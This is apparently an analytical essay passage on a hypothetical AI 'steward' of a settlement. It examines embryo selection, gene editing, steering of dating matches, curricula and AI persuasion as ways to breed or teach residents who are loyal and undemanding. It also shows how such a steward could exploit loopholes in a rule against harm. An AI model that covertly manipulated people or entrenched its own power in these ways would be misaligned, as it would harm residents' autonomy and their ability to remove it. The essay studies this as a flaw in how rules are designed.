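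Nucleus Genomics' press release *Genomics Goes Public* claims that five embryos are enough to cut the risk of common conditions such as diabetes by more than half. Lencz and colleagues found that reductions of about 50% are possible for a disease that affects 5% of people or fewer, if the score explains a tenth of the underlying risk. But they assumed that the couple selects against a single disease and always takes the lowest-risk embryo. Rejecting only embryos in the top 2% for risk reduced the risk of disease by less than 10%.

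Choosing for several traits at once reduces the gain in each. If the steward gave equal weight to two equally accurate, unrelated scores, one for modest needs and one for agreeableness, each gain would fall by a factor of √2, from 0.34 to 0.24 standard deviations. Clinics also want an embryo that is likely to implant, and *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found that ranking by genetic risk and ranking by embryo quality often lead to different choices.

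The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) called polygenic embryo screening unproven in a statement that would limit it to supervised research (ASRM, 2025). The underlying opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (ASRM, 2025), rules out selecting for non-medical traits. These are professional guidelines, and embryo screening remains legal in the United States. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) describes how Australia, the UK, Italy, Switzerland and France restrict embryo selection, in various ways, to avoiding disease.

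Parents may be more willing to select for traits than they admit. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* reports a 2026 study of 1,467 American adults, led by Edmond Awad. The researchers asked about half of them which attributes they would test embryos for, and 79% said they would test for heart disease, 65% for low IQ and 58% for antisocial behaviour. The rest saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and chose between them. A higher chance of heart disease made people 40 percentage points less likely to pick an embryo, compared with 36 points for antisocial behaviour and 32 for low IQ. The pattern was similar among 623 adults in China.

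Awad describes this as deliberate ignorance, in which people are uneasy about asking for the information but act on it when they have it. The steward might therefore not need to compel anyone. It could put an "antisocial behaviour" score on every couple's report and let them choose, and many would choose the more compliant embryo for reasons of their own. But the choices in the study were hypothetical, and Awad and his co-authors warn that the scenarios made genetic prediction look much stronger than it is. Participants were also avoiding a bad trait, and parents might react differently to a score labelled "obedience".

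### Selecting again and again

The best-known example of repeated selection for a trait resembling loyalty is an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959, breeding silver foxes for tameness towards people. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut's 1999 account, the team usually let no more than 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. The tamest foxes, which the team called the elite, sought out human contact, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. The elite made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes, the share was 70% to 80%.

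Belyaev's team had no polygenic scores, so they watched the foxes grow up and selected them on their behaviour. They could also compare foxes from different families, whereas a couple at a clinic chooses among a few sibling embryos. Some of the foxes also developed floppy ears and patchy coats, which Trut attributed to selection for tameness. Lord and colleagues disputed part of this account in 2020, pointing out that the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected for tameness and some of these features were present. The rise in tameness is still good evidence that, at least in foxes, selection can increase a disposition to favour whoever does the selecting.

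Thirty human generations would take about 800 years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described a way to shorten this in a 2014 paper on embryo selection for cognitive enhancement. In their proposal, known as iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would:

1. Create a batch of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
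3. Combine these to make new embryos, and repeat.

Each cycle might take six months or less, and only the last would produce a child. Researchers have made working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but the proposal requires doing this reliably with human cells.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos once would add 11.5 IQ points, and that doing so ten times could add as many as 130, with diminishing returns. By the formula above, a gain of 11.5 points corresponds to an *r*² of 0.5, about three times that of the best polygenic score for IQ described here.

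If the steward's imaginary score for modest needs had an *r*² of 0.10, eight rounds of selection could shift needs by about 2.75 standard deviations, more than the 2.5 that would make 10 units enough. At six months a round, this would take four years. But the estimate assumes that every round works as well as the first. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, and a score estimated in today's population becomes less reliable as the embryos' DNA becomes less like that population's. Ordinary embryo selection is too weak to produce a convenient population in one generation, but iterated selection might be strong enough if the technology worked and somebody had built the right score.

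### Editing many genes

Gene editing could in theory produce a large change in a single step. A tool such as CRISPR alters an embryo's DNA at a chosen point, which suits diseases with a single genetic cause. For a trait that depends on thousands of variants, editing would require knowing which ones matter and changing many of them without damaging anything else.

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) modelled what would happen if that were possible in *Heritable polygenic editing*. Suppose each copy of a variant raises a trait by *β*, and a fraction *p* of the population's chromosomes carry the variant at that position. An average person has 2*p* copies, so removing them lowers the trait by 2*pβ*. The model adds this up over all the edited variants.

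Common variants that affect height change it by about 1 mm per copy at most. If half the copies in the population are the taller version, editing one variant to the shorter version makes an average person about 1 mm shorter, so the 15 cm reduction that Liao and his co-authors discussed would take about 150 edits.

Edits do far more where nearly everyone carries a harmful variant and a rare protective version exists. Visscher and colleagues calculated the effect of ten edits on each of several diseases:

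| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | With ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Of the conditions on this list, depression is the closest to the steward's interests, and editing affects it least. The model assumes that a disease occurs when a person's underlying liability passes a threshold. The edits for diabetes shift liability by about 1.6 standard deviations, while those for depression shift it by about 0.3, roughly the most that embryo selection could shift personality. Schwaba and colleagues similarly describe personality as influenced by a vast number of genetic variants that each have a very small effect. But researchers have hardly begun to study how rare variants affect personality, and some of those effects could be large.

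Visscher and colleagues give several reasons why real results would fall short of their model. Researchers know very few of the variants that cause common diseases, as opposed to variants that sit near the cause and are inherited with it. When they assumed that the top two of the ten edits for coronary disease changed only these nearby variants and so had no effect, the risk fell by a factor of 9.5 instead of 32.2. Editing tools also make unintended cuts, so the chance of damage rises with the number of edits. They think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become possible in about 30 years, but they call it highly uncertain whether that would ever be practical or desirable.

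Pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several traits, is another difficulty for both selection and editing. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency to higher IQ goes with a higher risk of anorexia and autism, and Schwaba and colleagues report that variants linked to openness to experience are also linked to most of the psychiatric disorders they examined. The steward case stipulates that the new people are healthy, but an agent that made large changes to temperament could not count on them being healthy.

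An AI agent couldn't count on controlling the values of people with edited genes either. Visscher and colleagues warn that people with radically different bodies and minds may come to have quite different values from people today. Someone edited to be calm and trusting, for example, might use that calm to think carefully about whether a machine should be in charge.

Law is a bigger obstacle to editing than to selection. In 2020 Baylis and colleagues reviewed the rules in 96 countries that had a relevant policy and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. In the United States, a budget provision that Congress first passed in 2015 and has repeatedly renewed stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of embryo editing. Private interest has grown anyway, and in 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics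 and Preventive, announced that they would research editing embryos to prevent disease.

### Whether an edited embryo becomes the same person

On Parfit's view of origins, an edited embryo still comes from the same egg and sperm, so it usually becomes the same person with different traits. But the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2022 that, in practice, editing would influence which embryo became a child, just as ordinary selection does. A responsible clinic would create and edit several embryos, test them, and transfer the one that turned out best. Sparrow concluded that for the foreseeable future, editing would neither benefit nor harm the children it produced, because without it they would probably not have existed.

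Suppose a couple has one viable embryo and will transfer it regardless. If the steward edits it so that the girl it becomes needs 10 units instead of 20, she is still the same girl, and we can ask whether the edit makes her better or worse off. Now suppose the couple has ten embryos, and the steward edits all of them and transfers the one with the cleanest result. If an embryologist would otherwise have chosen on unrelated grounds, there is a nine in ten chance that a different embryo would have become the child, even though the edit to the DNA could be identical to the one in the first case.

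Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder reached a similar position in a 2022 paper on gene editing and identity. They argued that editing, unlike selection, can benefit a particular child, but only if that child would have been born even without the editing.

Visscher and colleagues accept that large-scale editing may change who exists, but deny that this settles whether it is worth doing. They point out that public health measures can also change who exists. When doctors advise a couple to delay conception because of the Zika virus, a different child is born from a different egg and sperm, yet nobody thinks this makes the child's health irrelevant. They argue that editing should, at most, have a lower priority than treatments such as antibiotics and surgery, which help people who will exist anyway.

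This reply addresses a different question from Sparrow's. He asked whether editing benefits or harms the particular child who results, while Visscher and colleagues asked whether there are reasons to care how that child's life goes, so one can agree with both. The steward's rule against harm, however, covers only the effect on a particular child, so it could apply to the couple with one embryo but not to the couple with ten. A steward trying to keep the rule from applying would have a reason to make spare embryos, and it could truthfully call them a safety measure.

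## Steering partner choice and shaping culture

Partner choice also determines which children are born, and steering it doesn't require a laboratory. A steward that runs the settlement's dating service can influence who has children with whom before there are any embryos to select. Culture affects children only after they are born, but a steward that runs the schools can reach all of them.

### Who meets whom

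Dating services have more members than anyone could look through, so a program decides which profiles each member sees. Suppose 100 women and 100 men in the settlement are looking for partners, and the steward shows each woman ten of the men, so that only 1,000 of the 10,000 possible couples get a chance. Each woman chooses freely among her ten, and each man can turn her down, but the steward picked the ten and can also influence her choice among them, for example by ordering the profiles, labeling some of them or showing some faces more often.

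Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, tested labels and repetition. Participants answered personality questions and all received the same report, which seemed personal. They then looked at eight photographs and rated how willing they would be to message each person. For some participants, the program labelled four of the faces "+90% compatibility". For others, it had already shown four of the faces five times each, for a second at a time, without comment.

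In the first dating experiment, with 280 people, repetition raised the ratings by 0.24 standard deviations. The label had an effect of the same size, but it was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, which had about 200 people in its dating half, repetition raised ratings by 0.41 standard deviations. The label raised them by 0.21, which was again not significant. The label worked better when people rated political candidates. Agudo and Matute suggest that people resist open advice about dating more than covert influence. The second experiment supports this, but the first hardly does, since the two effects were equally large. In both experiments, people were reacting to photographs of fictitious candidates, which is very different from deciding whom to have a child with.

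People who use real dating apps notice some of the steering. In *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating*, which draws on interviews with young adults in China, one user describes being shown the same type of person repeatedly after liking one profile. The user then liked other types to see whether the recommendations would change, but also admits to just chatting with whoever the system recommends. In a settlement with only one dating service, a suspicious user could not switch to another and would have to meet people in person, in places like the canteen.

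### What matching does to a trait

Rearranging couples doesn't by itself change the average of an inherited trait. When the steward introduces a man with modest needs to one woman, he is no longer available to another. Suppose four residents need 16, 16, 24 and 24 units and, for simplicity, that children's needs are the average of their parents'. If residents with the same needs pair up, one couple's children need 16 units and the other's need 24. If residents with different needs pair up, all the children need 20. The average is 20 either way, provided both couples have the same number of children.

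The spread of the trait does change. *A quantitative genetic model for indirect genetic effects and genomic imprinting* shows that when similar people pair up, each genetic variant stays as common as before and the average stays put, but the variance changes. Variants that push the trait in the same direction end up together in the same people more often. For a trait that depends on many variants, the standard result after one generation is

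new genetic variance = old genetic variance × (1 + *ρ*/2)

where *ρ* is the correlation between partners' genetic values for the trait. It is positive if similar people pair up and negative if opposites do. The correlation is halved because matching affects only the half of the genetic variation that lies between families.

Couples already resemble each other somewhat. *Assortative Mating and Linkage Disequilibrium* cites correlations of 0.21 and 0.26 for height in two samples. Genetic resemblance seems weaker. *Genetic similarity between relatives provides evidence on the presence and history of assortative mating* puts the correlation between partners' polygenic scores at 0.07 for height, 0.04 for intelligence and 0.14 for educational attainment, although imprecise scores understate the true figures. A genetic correlation of 0.07 would increase the genetic variance by only 3.5%. Choice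 accounts for only part of couples' resemblance. *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, an analysis of 51,664 British couples, attributes some of the resemblance to factors that affect both partners and some to partners growing more alike.

A steward could aim for much stronger matching. Take again the 23 or so residents who are more than two standard deviations less agreeable than average, and suppose half the variation in agreeableness is genetic. If the steward paired similar people strongly enough to bring *ρ* to 0.5, the next generation would have about 30 such people. If it paired opposites, with *ρ* at −0.5, there would be about 16. A steward worried about a hard core of opponents would therefore do better to pair its critics with its admirers. But the matching would have to be several times stronger than any in the figures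 for real couples, and few people choose partners so unlike themselves.

To move the average, the steward needs some people to have more children than others. Animal breeders predict the result with a short equation:

response = heritability × selection difference

The selection difference is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation that offspring reliably inherit. The response is how much the trait's average changes in the next generation.

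Suppose again that needs average 20 units with a standard deviation of 4, and that their heritability is 0.5. The half of the residents with lower needs average 16.8 units and the other half 23.2. The steward finds partners for the first half sooner and leaves more of the second half single, so that the first half has 60% of the children. The average parent then needs

0.6 × 16.8 + 0.4 × 23.2 = 19.36 units

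The selection difference is 0.64 units and the response is half of that, 0.32. The next generation therefore needs 19.68 units on average, and a ration of 10 covers 51% of that instead of 50%. Choosing the best of ten embryos with a good score would have cut needs by about 1.4 units. At 0.32 units a generation, getting needs down to 10 units would take about 31 generations, or more than 800 years. Throughout that time, the steward would have to ensure that one half of the settlement had 50% more children than the other half, and someone would probably question the difference.

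### How a generation picks up its attitudes

Culture doesn't depend on who has children. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) note in *Curriculum and Ideology* that people get their political attitudes from parents, peers, third parties such as the media and the state, and their own experience. A simple model of the first three shows why it matters how many children a single source reaches.

Suppose each child picks up one attitude, such as trust in the steward, from one source: a parent with a probability of 60%, a school with 20% or a classmate with 20%. The classmate must have got it somewhere too. Follow the chain back far enough and it ends with a parent or a school. Parents are three times as likely a source as schools, so three quarters of children ultimately get the attitude from somebody's parents and one quarter from a school. In general, if *a* is the probability of copying a parent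 and *s* the probability of copying a school, the school's final share is

*k* = *s*/(*a* + *s*)

Classmates have no direction of their own, but they pass on what the school taught and so increase its share from 20% to 25%.

Let *q* be the fraction of the present generation that trusts the steward, and *u* the fraction of schooling that teaches such trust. In the next generation, the fraction that trusts the steward is

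(1 − *k*)*q* + *ku*

The table starts with 10% of people trusting the steward and sets *k* at 25%.

| Schools | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every school teaches trust | 32.5% | 49.4% | 62.0% |
| One school in five teaches trust; in the rest, teachers pass on whatever they happen to think | 14.5% | 18.8% | 22.8% |
| One school in five teaches trust; the rest teach distrust | 12.5% | 14.4% | 15.8% |

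In the first row, the share of people who don't trust the steward falls by a quarter every generation. In the last row, trust can never rise above 20% because the schools' effects cancel out. A single curriculum is therefore much more powerful than a few schools that teach the same thing equally well.

The model leaves out people's own experience. A girl who learned at school to trust the steward may reconsider when the rations arrive late for the third month in a row.

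### A new textbook

The Chinese government tried the approach in the first row of that table between 2004 and 2010, when it introduced a new politics textbook for high schools. It stated in official documents that it wanted students to trust the country's institutions. Provinces switched in different years, and only for students just starting high school, so two students from the same province who started a year apart could study different material.

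Cantoni and colleagues used this timing as a natural experiment, an event that divides people into groups almost as a researcher would. They surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They measured the difference between students who had used the new book and earlier students from the same province, then subtracted the difference between students of the same ages in provinces where both age groups had used the same book. This removes lasting differences between provinces and changes that affected all Chinese students of a given age.

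Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The effects on such views were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. They appeared with the first class to use the book and were about as large among students who had left school several years before the survey. The book did not change students' trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations or other people. The extra trust was therefore specific to the government that commissioned the book, which makes it close to a trait of loyalty.

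Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the percentage of people without a given view who adopted it because of the new book. The median rate across the survey questions was 8%, and the rate exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of them. For comparison, earlier research estimated a rate of 3% to 8% for the American channel Fox News.

In the model, *k* is the persuasion rate of a curriculum that every child studies. If *k* were 8% instead of 25%, trust in the steward would rise from 10% to 30% in three generations. If *k* were 20%, it would reach 54%. The 8% and 20% rates are for a change of textbook in one subject, and the old textbook was also official. A steward that controlled every subject might persuade more people.

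Some of the government's aims failed. The book was supposed to make students care more about the environment, but they came to care slightly less, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. Effects on national identity and political activity were not statistically significant. Students at Peking University are also an elite group, and some may have given answers they thought were safe. But 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 or below, which suggests that many felt free to criticize it.

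Greater trust may make people easier to govern, but this is less certain. In a separate survey of a broader and older population, Cantoni and colleagues found that people who trusted local officials more were less likely to join demonstrations or refuse to pay taxes. This correlation doesn't show that trust was the cause, since satisfied people may both trust officials and have no reason to demonstrate.

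### Forty-five years of another system

A textbook is a small part of a culture, but the division of Germany changed almost everything at once, from schools and television to jobs and pensions, for reasons unrelated to what people in each half wanted. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used the division to study whether a political system changes what its citizens want from the state.

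Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used answers from a large German survey in 1997 and 2002 about who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. In 1997, seven years after reunification, people from the East were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to say the state should than people from the West with similar income, education, age and employment. East Germany was poorer and received large transfers from the West, which gave its people a reason to favour the state whatever their upbringing. They estimated that these transfers explained about a quarter of the gap.

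Another explanation is that people who disliked state control had left. About three million East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But that alone would not explain why the gap shrank as individuals got older. By 2002 it had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of this came from people changing their minds and one third from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept closing at the same rate.

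When the same survey repeated the questions in 2017, convergence turned out to be slower than a straight-line projection had suggested. People who had answered all three times showed no significant further convergence after 2002. On care for the sick, the gap was still almost 10 points, and at the recent pace it would take another century to close. Some of the difference was also present among people born after reunification. On two of the five questions, those with a parent from the East were significantly more in favour of the state, while being born in the East itself made no clear difference. This fits a model in which people get these attitudes mainly from their parents, and it means that an attitude can persist after the institution that created it is gone.

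In the German figures, long experience as an adult seems to have had more effect than a short one as a child. The gap between East and West was 21 to 49 points among people born in 1930 or earlier, who were already teenagers when the division began. It was only 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, who were at most in their mid-teens at reunification. The youngest group had also spent its later teens in a united Germany, so these figures can't separate the effect of age from the effect of time.

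This result is mixed for the steward. East Germans came to want the kind of provision they had grown used to, so a population can learn to depend on an institution. But they didn't become easier to satisfy, and if anything they expected more from the state than West Germans did. In 1989 they also brought down the government that had taught them to expect it. A population raised to believe that everyone should be provided for may still choose a different provider.

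### What a conversation with AI can change

An AI can answer each person's objections, unlike textbooks and television, which give everyone the same message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

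Giving a model details of someone's views and background increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence helped much more, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Training a second model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen possible replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. So the steward wouldn't need detailed information about each resident or an especially large model.

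AI can now persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

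The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a human's speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation predicted persuasion very well, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. A steward that may not deceive anyone therefore loses little persuasive power. It could select hundreds of true facts that all support the same conclusion, and these findings don't settle whether that would count as manipulation.

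Most of the change was temporary. One month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. When researchers in the 2026 experiments contacted people again five to ten months later, usually about ten, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the AI had persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than fundraisers had persuaded them to give. When those people had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the fundraisers' was detectable.

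These numbers don't fit a constant rate of decay. If 60% of the change in opinion faded every month, almost none would remain after ten months, but about 14% did. The two sets of experiments used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. For residents who talk to the steward every day, these small lasting changes might add up, or a second hundred conversations might add nothing to the effect of the first hundred. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the practical effect may depend on how often people talk to AI, but their experiments tested only single conversations.

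People can also agree with a policy without wanting what it offers for themselves. Someone who has just read 37 claims about housing density may agree more strongly that the settlement should build smaller flats and still want a big one. East Germans' views of the state lasted for decades because people had organised their lives around it, and because nearly everything around them had reinforced those views for up to 45 years. A ten-minute conversation gives people a reason to change their answer, but they soon encounter other reasons in everyday life.

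### AI in upbringing

In the transmission model, a steward that supplies every child's AI tutor takes over the school's share of influence, so its *k* is 25%. If the same system also replaces classmates as the friend children talk to after school, the steward has 40% of the influence and parents have 60%. Trust in the steward then reaches 46% after one generation, compared with 32.5% when it has only the school's share. If parents also ask the system how to bring up their children, the steward's share is larger still.

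We can't infer much from the persuasion experiments about how far a real child would follow such a tutor, because the participants were adults who talked to a stranger for a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship, and a tutor might know a child for ten years. They also doubt that people outside a paid survey would sit through long, fact-filled conversations about politics, but a pupil can't leave a scheduled lesson. On the other hand, a month of daily conversations with a warm, personal chatbot made British adults only slightly more reliant on AI, and children often make fun of a teacher's enthusiasms.

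AI systems also learn from people, which creates a loop. Companies train language models on what people write, people change their views after talking to the models, and companies then train new models on what those people write next. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, so some of the next model's training text will come from earlier models.

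In the transmission model, a fixed curriculum that teaches trust 60% of the time stops raising trust once 60% of people have it. But suppose an AI tracks current opinion and always expresses trust 10 percentage points more often than people do. With *k* at 25%, trust rises by 2.5 points every round and doesn't level off, because the AI keeps adjusting to opinions it has already shifted. In any one round, its views would look like everyone else's with a small error. To notice the drift, someone would have to compare them with opinions from several rounds earlier.

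### The four means compared

The table sets the two means that work through living people beside the genetic ones. Shifts are in standard deviations after one generation.

| Means | First results | Whom it reaches | Shift in the average | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | When the children grow up | Children of couples who use IVF | 0.11 with an existing score for wellbeing; at most about 0.33 for personality | Not for the child |
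| Gene editing | When the children grow up, once the technique is safe | The same | About 0.3 for depression, in a model with ten edits | Not for the child, whose own children may inherit the edits |
| Partner choice | When the children grow up | Children of couples who met through the service | 0.08 in the worked example | Not for the child, but later couples can mix freely again |
| Culture | Within months or years | Almost everybody | 0.1 to 0.2 from one school textbook | Partly, over years or decades |

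One new textbook changed students' attitudes by about as many standard deviations as choosing the best of ten embryos could change a child's temperament with current polygenic scores. The traits differ, though, and a standard deviation of trust in officials isn't worth the same to the steward as one of cheerfulness. Getting the embryo result across a whole settlement would require every couple to go through IVF, while the textbook would require a printer and three years of lessons.

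The genetic means do have one advantage for a steward that thinks it might lose power. A new government can quickly replace the textbooks, and schools will produce students with different views within a few years, but it can't redo the choice of embryos for people already born. A steward that stays in charge, however, can correct its teaching with each new class, while a mistake in choosing embryos lasts a lifetime.

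Culture would therefore be the steward's strongest means, and partner choice the weakest for changing a population's average. But the case for culture is much better for loyal traits than for preferences that take few resources to satisfy. Chinese students learned to trust officials, but the lessons on protecting the environment, the closest that curriculum came to teaching restraint, had no significant effect. East Germans learned to rely on the state and wanted more from it. If the steward wants people who are content with 10 units, it would probably do better to build a settlement where nobody has ever seen a large flat than to teach people to like small ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln list getting used to a system as one way it might change what people want, but neither natural experiment tested whether people can get used to having less.

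The steward might still have a use for its dating service. Introducing two people, unlike teaching, changes who is born, and the rule against harm is hard to apply to acts that do that.

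## Why a rule against harming people permits it

Suppose the steward's dating service introduces Ana to Ben because both have modest needs. They have a daughter who needs 10 units a year and gets 10. Without the introduction, Ana would have had children with someone else, or none at all, and this daughter would never have existed. The steward would break the rule against harm only by leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been, so the introduction doesn't break it.

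The rule protects the parents' generation. A man who would have married happily is worse off if the steward keeps him single so that people with modest needs have more of the children. But the rule allows the steward to introduce people to partners they like at least as much as the ones they would have found, and to favour the matches that produce children with convenient preferences and traits.

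A rule against harming people restricts the steward even less in embryo selection, because the couple gets a healthy child either way. The child with ordinary needs is never born, so nobody has lost anything. Editing ten embryos and transferring the one with the cleanest edits is much the same, since without the editing a different embryo would probably have become the child.

A right not to be harmed would not help Ana and Ben's daughter, even if future people's rights were as strong as living people's, because the introduction did not harm her. Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have rights because they have a moral status as "expected persons", but that these rights are less stringent than those of living people.

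Teaching affects a child who exists whatever the steward does. Suppose a boy learns at school to like small rooms and plain food, so that as an adult he needs 10 units instead of 20. He gets 10 either way. Here we can compare his life with the one he would otherwise have had, and he seems better off, with 100% of his wants met instead of 50%. The same is true of a girl who was edited as an embryo, if her parents had only that embryo and would have transferred it without the edit too.

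So the rule fails in two ways. With matchmaking and selection, nobody would have been better off without them, and teaching and single-embryo editing seem to benefit the person affected. Fixing one problem leaves the other. Even if an act could harm people who owe their existence to it, Ana and Ben's daughter would still have everything she wants. And even if having few wants made people badly off, she still wouldn't have been better off without the introduction.

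Loyalty is a slightly harder case for the steward. A child who learns to trust it loses nothing if it governs well. But if it governs badly and a generation of trusting pupils keeps it in office, they are worse off than they would have been with ordinary schooling and a new government, so the rule forbids teaching them to trust it. The rule still permits choosing embryos disposed to trust it, because those children would not have existed under ordinary selection. A steward that expected to govern badly would therefore have a reason to choose such embryos rather than teach children to trust it.

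### The argument for cheap preferences

Philosophers who study justice between generations had found the problem with teaching without any AI in the picture. Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, examines subjective welfarism, the view that what matters is well-being and that people's own standards determine how well off they are. She concludes that it permits, and may even require, one generation to give the next cheap preferences. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

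1. Each generation owes the next one prospects for well-being at least as good as its own.
2. Well-being consists in having one's preferences satisfied.
3. Resources are scarce, but each generation has a lot of control over what the next will prefer.
4. With a given stock of resources, people with cheap preferences can satisfy more of them.

It is therefore permissible to meet this obligation by teaching children preferences that take few resources to satisfy. If resources become so scarce that nothing else will work, doing so is also a duty.

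Zwarthoed doesn't think subjective welfarism is the most plausible moral theory, but she studies it because any theory that gives some weight to how people judge their own lives will face a version of this difficulty.

Others had noticed this implication and disliked it. According to Zwarthoed, Bykvist (2009) worried in *Preference Formation and Intergenerational Justice* that educators could teach children to adjust their desires to worthless circumstances, and wanted limits on which preferences educators may encourage. In 1997 the political philosopher Brian Barry went further and gave up preference satisfaction as the measure of what we owe future people. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *"Equality of what?" and intergenerational justice*, accepted that the teaching could be permissible but saw a problem of fairness, since parents may use up the rest if their children will be content with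 little.

In the steward case, the rest is half the budget. The present residents have 50% of their wants met. If the steward owes the next generation only as much, people who need 10 units can have that with 5, which frees 5,000 units a year for the present residents or for the steward's own projects. The rule against harm permits this too. A boy with cheap preferences and 5 units has half his wants met, exactly as he would have had with ordinary preferences and 10. (If the designers applied the rule to the teaching and the ration cut separately, it would catch the cut, because a boy who already needed only 10 units would drop from 100% to 50%. A steward that treated both as a single plan would get away with it.)

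Zwarthoed thinks welfarists can answer the complaint about fairness. Children copy adults, so parents who want frugal children have to live frugally themselves. She quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who deliberately wore a watch his children wouldn't want to be seen with and clothes his sons had outgrown. Her main answer is that children should also learn to think for themselves, and since they may then revise their cheap preferences, their parents must leave them enough to do so. The argument about setting an example doesn't apply to an AI, which has no lifestyle for children to copy.

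Premise 4 also has a weakness, because a generation that wants more may produce more. The philosopher Richard Arneson pointed out that people with expensive tastes have more reason to work and invent. Zwarthoed replies that it would be rash to count on resources growing forever. In the steward case, a thousand people who each wanted 20 units might have built another greenhouse, which their contented successors have no reason to build, so the fixed budget may be partly a result of the plan.

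### Plastic trees

The same argument came up in the 1970s over plastic trees in Los Angeles. A new culvert had left too little soil for real trees along the middle of a major boulevard, so county officials decided to install more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs, with leaves wired to plumbing pipes. The county stopped installing them after vandals tore some down. Tribe's *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974) uses this story to introduce a broader question about environmental policy.

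Tribe was responding partly to a 1973 article in *Science* by Martin Krieger, who argued that people learn to want rare environments and that public policy could teach them to want environments that will be available cheaply. Of plastic trees, he wrote: "My guess is that there is very little wrong with them." His proposal is much closer to the steward's plan than the Los Angeles planting was, because it would change what people wanted from a tree, whereas the county had changed the trees themselves.

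Sagoff (1974), replying to Tribe in the *Yale Law Journal*, described a man in Oklahoma City who spent $7,000 on artificial turf and fake shrubs. His neighbours thought he was crazy until a drought killed all the other lawns. The man's case is less troubling than Krieger's proposal because he had his own reasons and changed only his own garden.

Tribe accepted that Krieger is right if human wants are all that matter. If analysts could find no want that real trees would serve better than plastic ones once people had been suitably educated, there would be no reason to choose real trees, which cost more and die more easily. Tribe thought people are right to balk at this conclusion, and that the mistake is to treat wants as the only measure. He compared planners who ignore their own influence on what people value to a marksman whose target is attached to his arm.

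His proposed remedy was to recognise rights in natural objects, so that a canyon or a forest would count for its own sake. He did not want to do this by imagining what a canyon would want, and he quoted a joke about Mineral King, a valley in California: why wouldn't it want to host a ski resort, after doing nothing for a billion years? But a rule against harming people doesn't cover a loss to the trees. Even if the steward's designers added a rule to protect trees, the steward could still raise contented people in small rooms with a protected forest outside.

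In Barry's version, the loss is again a loss to people. He imagined a future in which they walk on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing, and don't miss the real thing. He thought that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" like these. Zwarthoed, in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, makes the case harder by supposing that machines do everything plants and animals now do for human survival, and that people are at least as comfortable as today's Western middle class. As she says, counting satisfied preferences can't explain what is wrong with that world. She sets aside the non-identity problem and asks what these people lack, whoever they are.

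### Theories of what makes a life go well

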